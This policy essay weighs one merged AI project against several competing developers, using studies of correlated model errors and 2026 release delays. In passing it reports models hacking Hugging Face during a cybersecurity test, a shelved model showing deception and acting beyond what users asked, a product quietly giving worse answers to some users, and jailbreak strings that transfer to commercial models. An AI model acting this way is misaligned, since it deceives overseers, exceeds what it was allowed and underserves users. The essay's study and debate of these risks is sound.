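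Forethought names several assumptions that could prove wrong. One is its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control is below 10%. A reader with a much higher estimate might accept more concentrated power to reduce that risk. Another is that governments can regulate several companies well enough to stop them from racing recklessly. By the end of 2026 there was little sign of that. The leading developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement two months later. The same government would have had to run a single project, though, so this is a reason to doubt both options.

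### The case for one project

Each additional developer adds another chance of disaster (the unilateralist's curse), and a merger would remove these extra chances. A merged project could also pause when it found a problem. A company with a three-month lead loses half of it by pausing for six weeks, and if it pauses for four months, a less careful rival may overtake it. A Western project a year ahead of China could pause for much longer.

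In one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, the US government shuts down the trailing American projects and sells most of their computing power to the leader, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. That lead gives the company time to slow down and rebuild its models so that people can check what they are doing. The rebuilding works, but a small committee ends up in control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *AI 2027* did not recommend this course. In July 2026 the organization behind it, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

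In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defended another kind of centralization, an agreement led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, track AI chips to enforce the cap, and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Many companies could still sell today's AI, but a common authority would decide whether anyone may build something much more capable. This proposal fits the argument about mistakes better than a single developer does, because it centralizes the power to refuse, and a wrong refusal causes a delay that people can usually make up later.

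Merging all AI developers into one also centralizes the power to approve projects. As with Sah's investor who has a single manager, results would vary more, and nobody could take over after a ruinous one. A merger therefore makes most sense if its managers would use their freedom from rivals to be careful, but nothing in the arrangement forces them to.

### The case for several

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, published *All Watched Over* on the blog Windows on Theory in July 2026. He expects AI systems to keep getting larger and more expensive, so power will tend to collect in a few hands, or in the AI itself, unless people choose otherwise. Barak thinks that "no one entity should be in charge," however good its intentions, and he credits the success of the United States to its checks and balances rather than to saintly presidents. He also doubts that people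 can reach a decentralized future by centralized means, since violent revolutions often end in authoritarian rule.

Barak accepts that the dangers are real, but he points out that governments have used real dangers to take away freedoms before. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when it built the surveillance programs that Edward Snowden exposed. Barak thinks that, in hindsight, the loss of liberty was not worth it. But the country survived and partly reversed the overreach in these examples, so they don't settle what to do about a mistake it couldn't recover from.

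Konwinski, also writing in July 2026, addresses mistakes more directly. "Safety is error correction," he writes, arguing that medicine and aviation became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find faults. He complains that a handful of private companies now decide who may work on the most advanced systems and which lines of research are allowed. He proposes a "research commons," a publicly and philanthropically funded institution with enough computing power for independent scientists to study leading models without joining a leading company.

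However, aviation learned from crashes that each killed a limited number of people. Its lesson applies to AI only if researchers can find a system's faults before the worst of them causes damage. A commons that let a thousand outside scientists inspect a dangerous model would make it more likely that someone notices the danger, but letting each of them release such a model would bring back the unilateralist's curse. Konwinski's proposal is most convincing as a way to increase the number of people who can examine and criticize AI models.

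An incident in 2026 suggests how outsiders can help correct an AI developer's mistakes. Anthropic had adopted a policy that let its product quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems, and it reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski thinks the deeper fault was Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make such a decision. The policy was easy to undo, and customers who disliked it could switch to OpenAI or Google.

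In the other, more worrying case, OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. According to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the company noticed only after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Outside scrutiny did not prevent the hack, but the case shows that a leading developer can overlook a serious problem for months. A merged project, with no competitors watching it, might take even longer to notice one.

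Having several developers could also limit the damage if one company's model became dangerous. The other companies' models could help find and block its attacks, provided they were nearly as capable and free of the same flaw. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects carefully built AI systems to be among the best defenses against careless or malicious ones.

### Why rivals may make the same mistake

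Rival AI developers train similar kinds of neural network on much of the same text from the internet, hire from the same pool of researchers and copy one another's successful methods. Some also train their models on the output of other companies' models.

Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), examined more than 350 language models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

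Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be wrong on 1% of questions by chance, so only overlap above that counts as similarity. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The researchers also found that a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it, which is a problem for any developer that relies on one AI to check another.

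These studies used questions with known answers, and a shared blind spot about history or chemistry does not prove that two companies would overlook the same dangerous behavior. Evidence on security is a little more relevant. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available models to find strings of text that made those models obey harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial products. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's and Google's products therefore shared a weakness with models that neither company controlled, while Anthropic's choices had mostly avoided it.

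People who use the same AI can also lose their independence. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) called this algorithmic monoculture. In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants, and each can use its own judgment or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Each firm prefers the algorithm. But if both use it, the second firm to choose takes the next name on the same list without adding its own judgment, and the two firms together can make worse hires than if both had relied on their own judgment. Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect in commercial services for tasks such as recognizing speech and facial expressions, using eleven datasets. They found that every available service misread the same person more often than independent errors would explain, so switching services would not have helped those people.

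A rough calculation shows how correlation between developers' mistakes changes the choice between one developer and several. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous kind of model to be safe and releasing it.

| | One developer | Three that judge independently | Three that share one judgment half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one releases it | 10% | 27% | 19% |
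| All of them release it | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |

If a single release can harm everyone, the top row matters, and one developer is safest, followed by rivals that think alike. If the other companies' sound models can contain the damage, the bottom row matters more, and three independent developers are a hundred times safer than one, but three that often think alike are only twice as safe. The example holds the 10% fixed, although racing would probably raise it for rivals and a lack of critics would probably raise it for a monopolist.

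### Developers that held back in 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

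Inside OpenAI, the hierarchy worked as intended when one part of the company refused to approve a model that another part had built. The industry as a whole was still a polyarchy, because OpenAI's refusal didn't bind other companies, and a rival with a similar model and lower standards could have released its own. Refusing to release a model also doesn't by itself stop a company from using it in its own research, where some of the danger lies. According to reporting cited by VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones.

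On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and warned that it could last longer if progress by January was not good enough (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

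The delay hurts Anthropic's position but does little to slow the field. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought his group's model slightly underestimated the effect. Both can be right, because Anthropic's researchers keep working on better methods while the training run is delayed.

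Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new leading model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that if developers kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. He assumes, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a rule about how companies use their models could cause a longer delay than one company's pause.

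Amodei also tries to influence rivals through what he calls a "race to the top." When new employees choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition can spread good decisions as well as careless ones. But the evidence is his own account, and he admits that the method works best for a leading company, which also speeds up the whole field.

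### A government veto

In his November essay, Amodei proposed laws that would require the companies to be cautious. Developers would have to assess risks before training or internally using a new leading model, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, this would add a second level to the hierarchy, which would cover every American developer, unlike OpenAI's safety team. Forethought had suggested much the same compromise in 2024, in which several companies keep competing but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable system.

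A second approval helps more when the reviewer judges independently. With the three independent developers in the table, there is a 27% chance that at least one releases a dangerous model. If each model also needs approval from a government reviewer who errs as often but independently, the chance falls to 3%. If the reviewer accepts the company's own assessment half the time, it is 16%. Evaluators inside the companies could be more useful than they seem, because a reviewer who sees only what the company chooses to send will tend to repeat its mistakes.

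A veto would also block some safe models. If the company and the reviewer each independently reject 10% of safe models by mistake, 19% will be blocked or delayed. Delaying a model may delay a medicine, and Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes that harm seriously. He opposes a general pause and wants any decision to block a model to follow a clear administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgments.

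Lifland supports giving the government this power despite "many huge problems" with it, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. He doubts that officials can yet tell which models are dangerous, given the state of the science, and would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials can measure computing power without judging how dangerous a model is, so a cap leaves less room for mistakes. It would also slow harmless research.

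David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favor. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. He is right about costs. An assessment that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and all the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Such rules can leave fewer competitors, as the EU's privacy law may have done among small app makers, and so increase the concentration that makes mistakes worse.

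A law could reduce that danger by covering only the developers of the most capable models, as the Digital Markets Act covers only gatekeepers. Most of Amodei's proposals refer to such developers. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. An exemption broad enough to protect startups may therefore also exempt some models that could do harm.

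The critics also disagree about who should decide instead. In September Sacks argued that developers are responsible for making their products safe and called the fears about AI a "panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. That leaves each company as the only judge of its own models. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but he does not want the industry, or one chief executive whose company is winning, to set the pace. A leading company's motives deserve suspicion, since a rule that slows everyone can protect its position. But Anthropic's delay lost it time that its rivals did not lose, and a company interested only in regulatory capture would have had little reason to accept that.

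OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, praises competition for giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. But it also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Developers would therefore compete under a common limit, and whoever set it would hold a great deal of power.

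An American veto would not bind developers in China. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, the United States could slow down alone for about that long before Chinese developers caught up. Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His plan also had the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would have the United States pause AI research now and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have it resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.
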